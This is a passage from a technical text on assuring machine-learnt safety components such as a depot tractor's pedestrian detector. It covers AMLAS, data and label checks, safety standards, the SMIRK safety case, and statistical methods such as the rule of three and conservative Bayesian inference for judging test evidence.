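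Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through an aviation example with the same figures. A camera on a taxiing aircraft looks for "No Entry" signs, and the safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The network examines 12 images, and the software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. Losing the sign therefore takes seven misses. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability $p$, independently of the other images, then

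$$P(\text{sign missed})=\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^{i}(1-p)^{12-i}$$

This stays within 2 in 10,000 as long as $p$ is no more than about 0.124. Pai rounds the requirement down to 0.1, which allows the network to fail on one image in ten.

But the misses are not independent, because successive images look almost the same. The tolerable miss rate per image depends enormously on how strong this effect is, and also on the rule for braking:

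| Assumption about the 12 images | Highest miss rate per image that keeps within 2 encounters in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Independent misses; the tractor brakes after one detection | 49 percent |
| Independent misses; the tractor brakes after six detections | 12 percent |
| The detector misses a person in all 12 images or in none | 0.02 percent |

Pai acknowledges the problem and argues that the formula is acceptable for setting a requirement but not for showing that a network meets it, which requires tests on real sequences of images. This seems right, but the limit per image then gives little protection by itself. A network that missed the same tenth of all signs in every image would satisfy that limit and fail in one encounter out of ten. Pai also keeps the requirement per taxi operation, which is the one an assessor should care about.

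At the distance that matters, the tractors' detector missed 1 person in 125 in single images. If those misses were independent, the detector would be well within its allowed rate of missed encounters, but if it always missed the same person in every image of an encounter, it would miss 1 encounter in 125, which is 40 times the allowed rate. It is impossible to tell from the test report which case is closer to the truth, so the assessor should ask for recordings of whole approaches and count those in which the detector fails.

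### Averages and single scores

Even a detector that meets a per-encounter requirement can leave some people at much higher risk than others. Suppose again that 1 encounter in 100 involves somebody without a vest. A detector that never missed anyone in a vest but missed 1 in 50 of the others would miss somebody in 0.01 × 0.02 = 2 encounters in 10,000, exactly the rate the requirement allows. But a person without a vest would face 100 times the average risk of being missed.

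AMLAS deals with this by requiring robustness targets as well as performance targets. The developer lists the conditions that could affect the network, gives a range for each, and shows that performance holds across them. For the tractors, the list would include clothing, posture, lighting and how much of the person is behind a cart. The accountable person decides whether visitors may face a somewhat higher risk than staff, and can only do so if the results are broken down by condition.

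Paterson and colleagues illustrate stage 2 with a car that has to detect stop signs. They set three requirements: the network must find a sign in 95 percent of images within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in less than 1 percent of images, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They then combine them into one target, a "mean average precision" of at least 0.90. This score reflects missed signs, false detections and badly placed bounding boxes, so two networks can both score 0.90 even if one misses more signs and the other mistakes more advertisements for stop signs.

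Hawkins and colleagues warned in 2021 against relying too much on a single measure. Paterson and colleagues do require the developer to show that the combined target preserves the original requirements, but keeping the separate limits would be simpler, because it would save the developer that work and give the assessor one less argument to check.

### Whether the data suit the depot

AMLAS sorts requirements for data under four headings: relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy.

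Relevant data resemble what the system will meet in use. In Paterson and colleagues' example, the developer collects road images in Germany for a car that will drive in Britain, so somebody has to remove the signs that British roads do not have. For the tractors, pictures from ceiling security cameras would be a poor choice because they show people from above.

Completeness means covering the operating domain, and the number of combinations to cover grows quickly. Hawkins and colleagues consider a detector for 43 road signs, with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. At the depot, four kinds of lighting, five postures, four kinds of clothing and three degrees of concealment make 240. The manufacturer's test set has 2,000 people at the distance that matters, an average of about eight per combination, but it might contain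 hundreds of upright workers in good light and nobody kneeling behind a cart at night. The assessor can tabulate the combinations and ask about the empty cells. The manufacturer could collect the missing images, keep the tractors out of those conditions, or explain why the rest of the data is enough.

Developers often fill gaps in their data with synthetic images, as the developer described by Paterson and colleagues does for heavy rain. The assessor then needs some real images of the same condition to check that the network performs about as well on them as on the synthetic ones.

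Data can cover every condition and still be badly balanced. Hawkins and colleagues mention a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6 percent of the training data came from men. A balanced set does not have to match the depot's proportions. If only 1 person in 100 goes without a vest, a sample with the same proportions may contain too few such people for the network to learn from, and the developer should collect more examples of them. However, to estimate how often the detector fails in service, the assessor needs data in the real proportions or has to weight the results to match them.

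### Checking the labels

Accuracy mostly concerns the labels. If the people drawing boxes overlook a worker who is half hidden by a cart, the mistake in a training image trains the network to treat half-hidden workers as background. In a test image, the worker is unlabeled, so the test program cannot count a miss if the network fails to detect the worker, and it counts a false alarm if the network succeeds.

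The tractors' test report is based on 20 misses among 20,000 people. If the labellers mislabelled only 1 person in 500, 40 labels would be wrong, twice the number of misses. The assessor can take a random sample of images, have two people label them without seeing the original labels, and compare the results. The sample should contain extra images from dark or crowded scenes, where mistakes are most likely. If the manufacturer used an older detector to suggest the boxes, the assessor should look especially hard for people the older detector tends to miss, since a tired labeller may accept its suggestions without checking them.

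Labellers can also disagree in good faith, for example about where a hidden leg ends, so they need written rules. How a team resolves disagreements can affect the model's accuracy. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which a model's errors fell by 30 percent when the researchers used labels that three specialists had agreed on through discussion, instead of the same specialists' majority vote.

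### Keeping the test data separate

AMLAS requires three sets of data. The developers train and tune the network on development data and compare candidate networks on internal test data. A separate team holds the verification data and uses it only after the developers consider a network ready for release.

The verification data have to stay hidden from developers because they can nearly always train a network to get particular images right. If they learn that it missed a man crouching by a yellow cart, they can add that picture to the training set, and the new network will pass the test while still missing people who crouch by blue carts. Once developers have studied the failures, the team therefore needs new images to verify the next version.

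Keeping each video in one set prevents the near-identical frames mentioned earlier from being split between sets. But the same 30 workers in the same aisles may still appear in every set, and the test will then be weak evidence of how the component performs with a stranger. The manufacturer could divide the images by person, day and aisle. To check that the sets are separate, the assessor can search for near-duplicates across them and ask for the access records of the folder that holds the verification data.

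Paterson and colleagues want the verification data to contain a disproportionate number of difficult but realistic cases, and they encourage the team to collect them with an adversarial mindset. This is a good way to find faults, but the miss rate on such data does not estimate the miss rate at the depot. The manufacturer needs a representative set to estimate that rate, and how many encounters the set should contain is a separate statistical question.

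### Tracing a training run

With conventional code, an assessor can ask for the source. The nearest equivalent for a network is the record of how the developer made it. AMLAS calls for a development log that explains the choice of network, the settings, the software tools and the trade-offs. An assessor could start from the file on one of the tractors and ask for:

- a checksum, to show that this is the network the testers tested
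- the exact versions of the images, labels and training code
- the settings, including the random numbers that started the training
- the origin of any network that the developer used as a starting point
- the other candidates, and the reason for choosing this one.

Developers often begin with a network that somebody else has trained, to save time and computing. Paterson and colleagues give the example of reusing one from an autonomous truck. The new network may inherit weaknesses from data that the tractors' manufacturer has never seen, so the log should state what the developer knows about these weaknesses.

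The number of candidate networks matters because one of them can score well by luck. If the manufacturer trained 200 networks and kept the one with the best internal score, that score probably overstates the network's performance, and the assessor should give more weight to the result on the hidden data. The assessor can also ask the manufacturer to repeat the training. Training involves chance, so the new network may differ from the original, but if it performs much worse, the original may have done well by luck or the training record may be incomplete.

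### Proofs, and tests on the real hardware

For some networks, mathematical methods can provide proofs as well as test results. A typical proof shows that the network's answer for a particular image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Hawkins and colleagues point out that such a proof reveals little about how well the network will work in rain. Paterson and colleagues describe a more useful version, which models fog directly and finds the density at which a network stops meeting its target, though somebody still has to relate the modelled fog to real fog. They also report that these techniques are too slow for many of the large networks used in industry, so the argument for the tractors will probably have to rely mostly on testing.

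The network then moves from the developer's computers to the tractor's, which are usually smaller. The conversion software may store the parameters less precisely to save memory, and the network's score for a person may drop from just above the braking threshold to just below it. The developer can catch this by running the verification tests again on the tractor's hardware. In the 2025 version of AMLAS, the developer also keeps a log of assumptions about the hardware, software libraries and conditions of use, so that someone can check them at each update.

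### What explanation methods can add

Explanation methods are meant to show why a network gave a particular answer. One common method colours the pixels that influenced the answer most. Another searches for a small change to the image that would have reversed the answer.

These methods are useful for suggesting what to test. If the coloured pixels cluster on workers' vests, the assessor has a reason to think that the detector depends on vests. The manufacturer can then edit the vests out of several hundred test images and count the extra misses, which gives strong evidence about whether it does.

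A reassuring picture is much weaker evidence. Even if the colours cover the whole person, the picture describes only one image out of millions, and only approximately summarises what the network did. No collection of such pictures gives a miss rate, so they cannot show that the detector is within its budget.

Explanations can be more useful when a person uses them before acting. Hawkins and colleagues describe a DeepMind system for eye disease that maps the tissue in a scan and suggests a diagnosis. They propose testing the maps by showing them to clinicians without the diagnosis. On the tractor, nobody could read an explanation in the half second before braking has to start. Explanations might still help engineers investigate a near miss.

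### What other guidance adds

AMLAS is voluntary and applies to any industry. Several other documents cover similar ground, and each would draw the assessor's attention to something different.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the two main safety standards for road vehicles, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, to systems that contain AI. It treats a data set much like a component, with its own requirements, design, verification and maintenance, and it also covers confidence in the software tools used for training. The depot's assessor could use both ideas, since a labelling program that shifted every box slightly to the left would damage the detector without leaving any trace in the detector's code.

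ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, is a technical report that links AI to IEC 61508. It helps with the question of whether ordinary functional safety standards are enough. The report sorts AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** developers can follow existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not sufficient, but developers can identify other methods that achieve the necessary properties.
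- **Class III:** no known set of methods would do so.

Usage levels describe what the AI does. At level A it is part of the safety function, at level B engineers use it only to develop the safety function, at level C it can affect safety indirectly, and at level D it cannot affect safety at all. The tractors' detector is at level A and, given the safeguards around it, probably in class II. A program that only chose efficient routes might be at level C or D. An assessor can use the classification to judge how concerned to be, but the report contains no requirements for a manufacturer to meet.

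The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British network of practitioners, publishes assurance objectives for autonomous systems at three levels: the computation, the architecture around it and the platform as a whole. The objectives specify what to achieve but not how. Some cover details that a busy team could neglect, such as errors introduced while preparing data for the network, or the need to keep information that investigators would use after an incident. Hawkins and colleagues recommend using AMLAS together with guidance of this kind, because AMLAS covers only the learned component.

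Aviation's draft standard, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), defines that boundary more carefully. Its "machine learning constituent" consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run, and engineers assure it as a single entity. For the tractors, it would include the code that resizes each camera image, and arguably should include the rule about six detections out of 12. Pai counts that rule as part of the learned component, whereas an earlier study of the same aircraft system assigned it to the braking controller. Either choice can work, but if each team thinks the rule belongs to the other, it may go untested.

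The August 2025 draft covers only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service. It goes no higher than design assurance level C, so it might not cover a detector whose failure could kill somebody, although an independent backup can reduce the level that each part requires.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

Companies seldom publish safety cases for learned components. One exception is SMIRK, an emergency braking system for cars that exists only in a simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) released its code, its data and a complete safety case for its learned component. They believe this was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by anyone other than its developers.

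SMIRK's radar detects objects on a collision course. When one is less than four seconds away, a network uses the camera image to classify it as a pedestrian or not. A second network, the anomaly detector, then compares the pedestrian's image with the training data. If the image differs too much from that data, SMIRK does not brake. This would be a strange choice for the tractors, for which stopping is usually the safe response to an unfamiliar object. On a country road, however, braking suddenly for no reason can also kill, and the team reasoned that the driver could brake for a pedestrian SMIRK had missed.

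The operating domain is about as easy as possible: a single-lane rural road, clear daylight, no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. Even so, the safety case needed 34 items of evidence.

The team generated all its images in the simulator. Eight human figures each followed 616 scripted routes, which gave 4,928 scenarios. The team trained the network on three of the figures, used two for internal tests and kept three for verification: a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. Engineers from a different company led the verification. Splitting the data by figure is stricter than splitting it by image, but eight figures are a very small sample of people. The simulator also had no girls or female construction workers.

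On the 208,884 verification images, the main results were as follows:

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians correctly detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

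Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but an assessor would question the last row. The written requirement is that 99 percent of five-image sequences contain no more than one miss, so no more than 1 percent may contain two or more. The team's result was 2.3 percent, which passes only because the team compared it with a limit of 3 percent.

The anomaly detector reduced false detections as the team intended, but it also caused 2,762 more misses across the verification set. Of these, 2,546 were images of the construction worker, probably because the three figures in the training data wore casual or business clothes. SMIRK also follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so after one rejection it ignores the person for the rest of the approach. The resulting run of misses is the worst case in the failure budget.

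The tests of the complete system did not reveal the problem. In 25 scripted approaches, SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity every time and avoided a collision in 23; in the other two, the pedestrian started too close. Only four approaches involved the construction worker, and the anomaly detector rejected only about 4 percent of his images, so four successes are weak evidence that SMIRK handles him reliably.

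Another weakness is where the limits came from. The team took the 93 percent from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked that it worked in the simulator. They did not derive it from a tolerable number of accidents, as was done for the tractors, so meeting it does not show that SMIRK would be safe enough on a road. Borg and colleagues are open about other weaknesses. A simulated scene contains only what somebody puts in it, so the network saw very few things that were not people. They stress that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

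SMIRK is still useful because outsiders can check it in this much detail, although its detector, YOLOv5, is now several generations old and ISO 21448, a draft when the team applied it, has since become a full standard. Paterson and colleagues cite SMIRK as independent evidence about AMLAS, along with applications of the method to a wildfire alert system and to software that recommends drug doses for sepsis. These cases show that different teams can follow AMLAS. None compares AMLAS with another method, so they do not show that it leads to safer systems. Paterson and colleagues list as open questions how to define precise safety metrics for a network and how to justify the data requirements.

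They also describe a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer that has gone further than SMIRK, into clinical use. After deployment, an unforeseen hazard emerged. The tool could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue. The team had to go back to the hazard analysis behind stage 1.

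## Deciding how much the test results prove

The failure budget worked out earlier allows the tractors' detector to miss the person in 2 encounters out of 10,000. Suppose the manufacturer records 5,000 encounters at the depot and the detector misses nobody. A detector that misses the person in 4 encounters out of 10,000, twice the budget, would also get through 5,000 encounters without a miss about 14 percent of the time. The assessor needs to know how many encounters without a miss are enough to rule out a detector that is over budget.

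### The rule of three

If a detector misses the person in a fraction $p$ of encounters, and the encounters are independent, the chance of no misses in $n$ encounters is $(1-p)^n$. The usual convention is to rule out any value of $p$ that would produce a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

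$$p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}=\frac{2.996}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, the 5,000 clean encounters show only that the miss rate is at most about 6 in 10,000. To lower that limit to 2 in 10,000, the manufacturer needs 3/0.0002 = 15,000 clean encounters.

If the detector misses one person during the test, the calculation has to include the chance of exactly one miss:

$$(1-p)^n+np(1-p)^{n-1}=0.05$$

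The solution is $np\approx4.74$, so the test needs about 23,700 encounters in total. The last column of the table shows the test the detector would need if the depot had no scanner and the detector alone had to meet the whole target of 2 strikes in 10 million encounters. The times assume that all 50 tractors collect data, at 2,000 encounters a working day.

| Misses in the test | Encounters needed for 2 in 10,000 | Encounters needed for 2 in 10 million |
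|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 (8 working days) | 15 million (30 years) |
| 1 | 23,700 (12 working days) | 23.7 million (47 years) |
| 2 | 31,500 (16 working days) | 31.5 million (63 years) |

The 95 percent confidence in these figures means that a detector exactly at the limit would fail the test 95 percent of the time. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that this is very different from a 95 percent probability that the detector is within its budget, which also depends on what the assessor knew before the test.

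Good detectors often fail the test too. One that misses 1 person in 10,000, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 15,000 encounters without a miss. After one miss, the manufacturer will be tempted to continue to 23,700 encounters and hope for no more. But a detector at the limit would pass this two-stage test about 7.6 percent of the time, because it gets two chances. The manufacturer and the assessor should therefore agree on the test's length and the number of misses allowed before testing starts.

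### How the count can mislead

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes developers who want to "put in the numbers" from their operating records and read off an integrity level. This generally doesn't work, because the arithmetic requires independent trials, the same distribution of inputs in the test as in service, and perfect detection of failures.

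Counting each camera image as a separate trial is an easy mistake. A test report might list 15,000 images without a miss, but at 12 images per encounter, they come from only 1,250 encounters. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on the miss rate of 24 in 10,000, which is 12 times the budget. The encounters may not be independent either. If the same 30 workers appear throughout, and the detector's mistakes depend mainly on who is in the picture, the test is closer to 30 trials than to 1,250, and it rules out only a detector that misses more than about one person in ten.

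*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) calculates how much confidence an assessor can justify in the worst case when they have some doubt that the results are independent. As clean results accumulate, this confidence rises at first, then falls towards zero. A very long clean run could mean that the system is reliable, or that it has spent the whole time in easy conditions.

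The test can also be easier than the conditions in service. Suppose the manufacturer records all 15,000 encounters by day, but 1 encounter in 20 happens on the dimly lit night shift. A detector that never misses anyone by day but misses 1 person in 100 at night would get a perfect score, then miss 5 people in 10,000 in service. Ladkin and Littlewood require inputs to have the same distribution in the test as in service, which no test of a camera can strictly achieve. The depot could get fairly close by choosing encounters at random from a full year of its own recordings.

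Some differences between test conditions and service conditions are hard to notice. Ladkin and Littlewood mention a developer who assured assessors that some software did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Testing with a good GPS signal would not have revealed this dependence, no matter how many hours the software ran without failure.

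Wrong labels hide failures. If the people checking the recordings overlook half of the detector's misses, the depot needs 30,000 encounters with no recorded miss, instead of 15,000, to support the same claim. Checking only the encounters in which the scanner registered something that the detector missed would save labour, but it would never reveal the people whom both sensors miss, who are the ones the tractors hit.

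Another reason false alarms are difficult to judge is that when a tractor brakes, nobody sees what would have happened if it had carried on, so a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe using data logged before the intervention to simulate what would have happened without it, but they caution that the result depends on the model and may not be definitive.

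Finally, the manufacturer may have tuned the detector to the test. Testing each retrained version on new encounters prevents this, but with enough attempts a version may still pass by chance. If the manufacturer submits 14 versions, each exactly at the limit, and tests each on new encounters, there is a roughly even chance that at least one will pass. The assessor should therefore ask how many versions the manufacturer tested, not just read the report on the last one.

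Some engineers reject this kind of statistics for software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) gives the example of a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it had started running on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing and then failed on 29 February 2020. IEC 61508 nevertheless contains a table based on the rule of three, with 3,000 failure-free demands for SIL 2 and 300,000 for SIL 4. DO-178C gives no guidance on such methods because its writers lacked confidence in the results.

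The leap-year program is a good argument against counting hours, because all 35,040 hours of testing covered the same few kinds of date. It is a weaker argument against sampling encounters at random from the conditions in which the tractors will work, because a sample that included leap days would have exposed the fault. Daniels and Tudor also say that one failure means starting the experiment again. That is right if the developer then changes the software, as usually happens. If the developer doesn't change it, the 23,700 figure applies.

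### The limits of testing

The depot's 15,000 encounters are a modest requirement by the standards of critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. At that rate, observing a single failure would take over a million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

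In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend a target of a billionth of a failure per hour as reasonable. A critical system that fails at that rate would have about a 10 percent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. They conclude that nobody can show that complex software meets the target, even if it does.

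One might hope to do better by fixing each fault and extrapolating the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini show why the returns diminish, using test records from a command and control system:

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to the next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

From the first row to the last, testing time increased almost 12-fold, but reliability increased less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early. Those that remain rarely cause failures, so removing one makes little difference. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

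Butler and Finelli did the extrapolation for six experimental programs. In one, removing the first few bugs had reduced the failure rate from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent. At the same pace, the developers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini observe that running the repaired software for a long time without seeing a failure seems to be the only way to become confident in the repair. This is an even bigger problem when the repair means retraining a network.

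The best-known calculation for road vehicles is in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. By the rule of three, an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. To estimate a rate of that size to within 20 percent, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

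### What earlier evidence can add

The rule of three leaves out what the assessor already knows about the detector. By this stage the assessor has examined the training data, the development log and the earlier test results, and can use Bayesian statistics to include that knowledge. The assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability for every possible miss rate, and updates it with the new test results.

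However, when testing produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone could justify a complete one. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial prior, such as an assessor's statement that "I am 90 percent sure that the miss rate is no more than 2 in 100,000", which is a tenth of the budget. Among all the priors that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

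Let $\varepsilon$ be the stricter rate that the assessor has confidence in, $\theta$ that confidence, and $p$ the budget. After $n$ clean encounters, the theorem that Zhao and colleagues prove gives

$$P(\text{within budget})\ge\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

In the least favourable case, a good detector only just meets the stricter rate, and a bad one is only just over budget, where a test has most trouble exposing it. To be 95 percent sure that the detector is within budget, the assessor needs

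$$n\approx\frac{\ln\big(19(1-\theta)/\theta\big)}{p-\varepsilon}$$

With $\theta=0.9$, $p=0.0002$ and $\varepsilon=0.00002$, this is $\ln(2.11)/0.00018$, or about 4,150 encounters. Other starting points give very different answers:

| Confidence before the test that the miss rate is at most 2 in 100,000 | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 4,150 |
| 70 percent | 11,700 |
| 50 percent | 16,400 |
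| 10 percent | 28,600 |

The method is only as conservative as the assessor's starting confidence. An assessor who starts at 50 percent gains nothing over the rule of three, and one who starts at 95 percent needs no test. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the number on experience, by asking what fraction of similar systems with similar evidence turned out to be as good as their developers expected. They base their own 90 percent partly on the idea of a simple safety channel, without machine learning, that engineers can verify by conventional means. At the depot, that reasoning supports confidence in the scanner, but 90 percent would be hard to defend for a learned detector, because such detectors have a much shorter record.

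For road vehicles, the same method reduces RAND's 275 million miles to 69 million if the assessor starts 90 percent sure that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, and raises it to 476 million if the assessor starts only 10 percent sure.

A single miss greatly increases the amount of testing needed. Suppose the assessor who started at 90 percent also believes that no detector could miss fewer than 1 person in a million. If the detector misses one person during the test, the number of encounters needed rises from 4,150 to about 30,400, more than under the classical calculation. This is because the least favourable prior is now one in which a good detector would almost never miss anyone, so one miss is strong evidence that this detector is not a good one.

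Salako and Muhammad found that the type of failure also matters. If a log records only that the system failed, and not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm, an assessor can reach a conclusion that looks cautious but is too optimistic. In one of their examples, a monitor fails once after roughly 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows the type of failure needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain the same confidence, some 1,000 times as many as an assessor who doesn't know the type. Their numbers are illustrative and much larger than anything at the depot, but the depot should still log misses and false alarms separately, which is easy to do.

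Zhao and colleagues also considered what happens when the developer releases a new version. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which was just enough to support the safety claim. An assessor who is 99 percent sure that the new version is no worse needs another 19 million miles. One who is only 80 percent sure needs 170 million, more than the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor no longer has any direct reason to trust the new version. A manufacturer's claim that it only retrained the system a little therefore counts as support only if the manufacturer has evidence for it.

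### Weighting results by operating condition

A single miss rate describes the mixture of conditions in the test, which may differ from the mixture at the depot. The correction is to calculate a rate for each condition and weight it by how often that condition occurs in service:

$$\text{miss rate in service}=\sum_s w_s\,p_s$$

Here $w_s$ is the share of encounters in condition $s$, and $p_s$ is the miss rate in that condition. Suppose the detector missed 1 person in 19,000 encounters by day and 2 in 1,000 at night. The pooled rate is 3 in 20,000, or 1.5 in 10,000, which is within the budget. But if 30 percent of the depot's encounters happen at night, the weighted rate is 0.7 × 1/19,000 + 0.3 × 2/1,000, or about 6.4 in 10,000, more than three times the budget. Nearly all of that comes from two misses at night, so the manufacturer's most useful next step is to record more night encounters.

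Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, turn this idea into a method for updating the evidence while a system operates. They divide the operating domain into situations, such as "rainy, at night", and count successes and failures separately for each. If the system estimates an 80 percent chance that it is raining, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the failure count for dry weather. From each pair of counts, the method calculates an expected success rate and a measure of uncertainty, which shrinks as results accumulate. It then combines the results for all situations, weighting each by how often the situation occurs.

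To test the method, they trained a recent object detector, YOLOv12, on a large set of American road images and measured how many of the people in 10,000 other images it found:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
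| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure does not show that the detector missed most of the people in fog at dawn or dusk. With only 22 people in that row, the true rate could be well above or below 25 percent, but is very unlikely to be near 65. When Herd and colleagues combined the situations again, the overall success rate was still 65.3 percent because they took the weights from the same images, but the uncertainty was about 21 times as large as in the pooled estimate. The depot would get a different overall rate if it used weights from its own shifts.

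They also tested the effect of wrongly counting some clear-day results as fog results. As the share of misplaced results grew, the estimate for fog became steadily more optimistic. Even a small share had a visible effect because there were so few real fog results to outweigh it. A depot would misassign results in the same way if it judged the lighting from the timetable while somebody was switching off half the lamps.

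Splitting the results also increases the amount of data needed. In CUBICS, a situation needs about 5,000 clean encounters before its expected miss rate falls to 2 in 10,000. The earlier list of lighting, postures, clothing and concealment had 240 combinations, so showing this for all of them would take 1.2 million encounters, and far more in practice because some combinations are rare. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest grouping situations in a hierarchy. They also point out that the method never discounts old results and does not cover conditions that nobody listed. For the tractors, it makes sense to split only by the few conditions that the assessor has reason to think matter, starting with clothing and light.

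### Robustness tests, simulation and proofs

Some situations are too rare or too dangerous to record often enough. For example, it would be too dangerous to have people step in front of a loaded tractor 15,000 times. Other kinds of evidence can help, but none supports the same claim as a count of encounters.

| Evidence | Example | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness test | Darken 2,000 recorded approaches in steps and count the extra misses | The miss rate stays low down to a stated light level | How often the depot is darker than that |
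| Simulation | Generate people stepping out from behind carts at every angle | The tractor stops in these generated scenes | Whether real scenes would give the same result |
| Formal verification | Prove that no change in brightness of up to 10 percent makes the network lose a person in a given image | The claim holds for every such change, including those nobody tried | Everything outside the set of images the proof covers |

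A robustness test is most useful when it finds the point where performance collapses. If misses start to rise at 50 lux, the depot can measure the light in its aisles and keep the tractors out of the darker ones. A formal proof covers every case in its set, so it needs no sample size. But a proof about 2,000 recorded images doesn't cover a visitor who appears in none of them, so the assessor still needs a representative sample of encounters. Zhao and colleagues treat evidence from simulation and verification as reasons for confidence before the operational test, so this evidence would enter the earlier calculation through $\theta$. That seems the right place for it, since neither kind can be added to the count of real encounters.

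Simulation is much faster than road testing, but simulated miles count as real ones only if somebody has shown that the simulator reproduces what matters on the road. Replaying 15 million half-second encounters would take one computer about 87 days, whereas the fleet would need 30 years to have them. By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. If the simulated miles counted as real ones, they would be over 30 times the 275 million that RAND's calculation calls for.

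An assessor can check whether the simulator is realistic enough by having the manufacturer rebuild real encounters in it, with the same person, cart and lighting, and run the detector on both versions. The cases the detector got wrong are the most informative. At 6 to 8 metres, it missed 16 people in the real test images. If it finds 12 of them in the simulated copies, the simulator is too easy and the miss rates it produces are too low. The assessor should compare each condition separately, since a simulator can match reality on average while making dark clothing too easy to see.

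The tractor's simulated movement needs its own check. A simulator set up with two-tonne loads would stop every tractor within six metres, but real tractors towing three tonnes need about 7.7 metres. It also helps to hold back some real recordings while the engineers adjust the simulator, then see whether it predicts them.

The rule of three applies to this check too. If the detector gives the same answer in every one of 200 matched pairs, up to 1.5 percent of encounters could still turn out differently in reality, which is 75 times the miss rate the budget allows. Simulation that passes this check is good for finding faults and comparing versions, but it can't by itself show that the miss rate is as low as 2 in 10,000.

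### What a fleet's mileage can establish

Automated cars have been building up the kind of operating record that the tractors lack. Between 2009 and 2015, Google's test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and were involved in 11 crashes. Two of these involved injuries and none a death. According to Kalra and Paddock, researchers who compared the record with human driving found signs of fewer minor crashes but could draw no conclusion about injuries or deaths. The mileage needed depends on how common the outcome is among human drivers:

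| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one needed to show a rate no higher |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |

Even if no one had died in Waymo's first 20 million miles, that record would have ruled out only death rates more than about 14 times that of human drivers.

Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles, with 20 reported injuries and no deaths. Human drivers would have had about 77 injuries over that distance. The 95 percent upper limit on the fleet's injury rate is about 29 per 100 million miles, so chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. But human drivers would have had only about one death on average, and roughly a third of the time they would have had none. The fleet's record is therefore good evidence about injuries and very weak evidence about deaths. Fewer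 injuries could plausibly mean fewer deaths, but that depends on how crashes happen, and the mileage does not test it.

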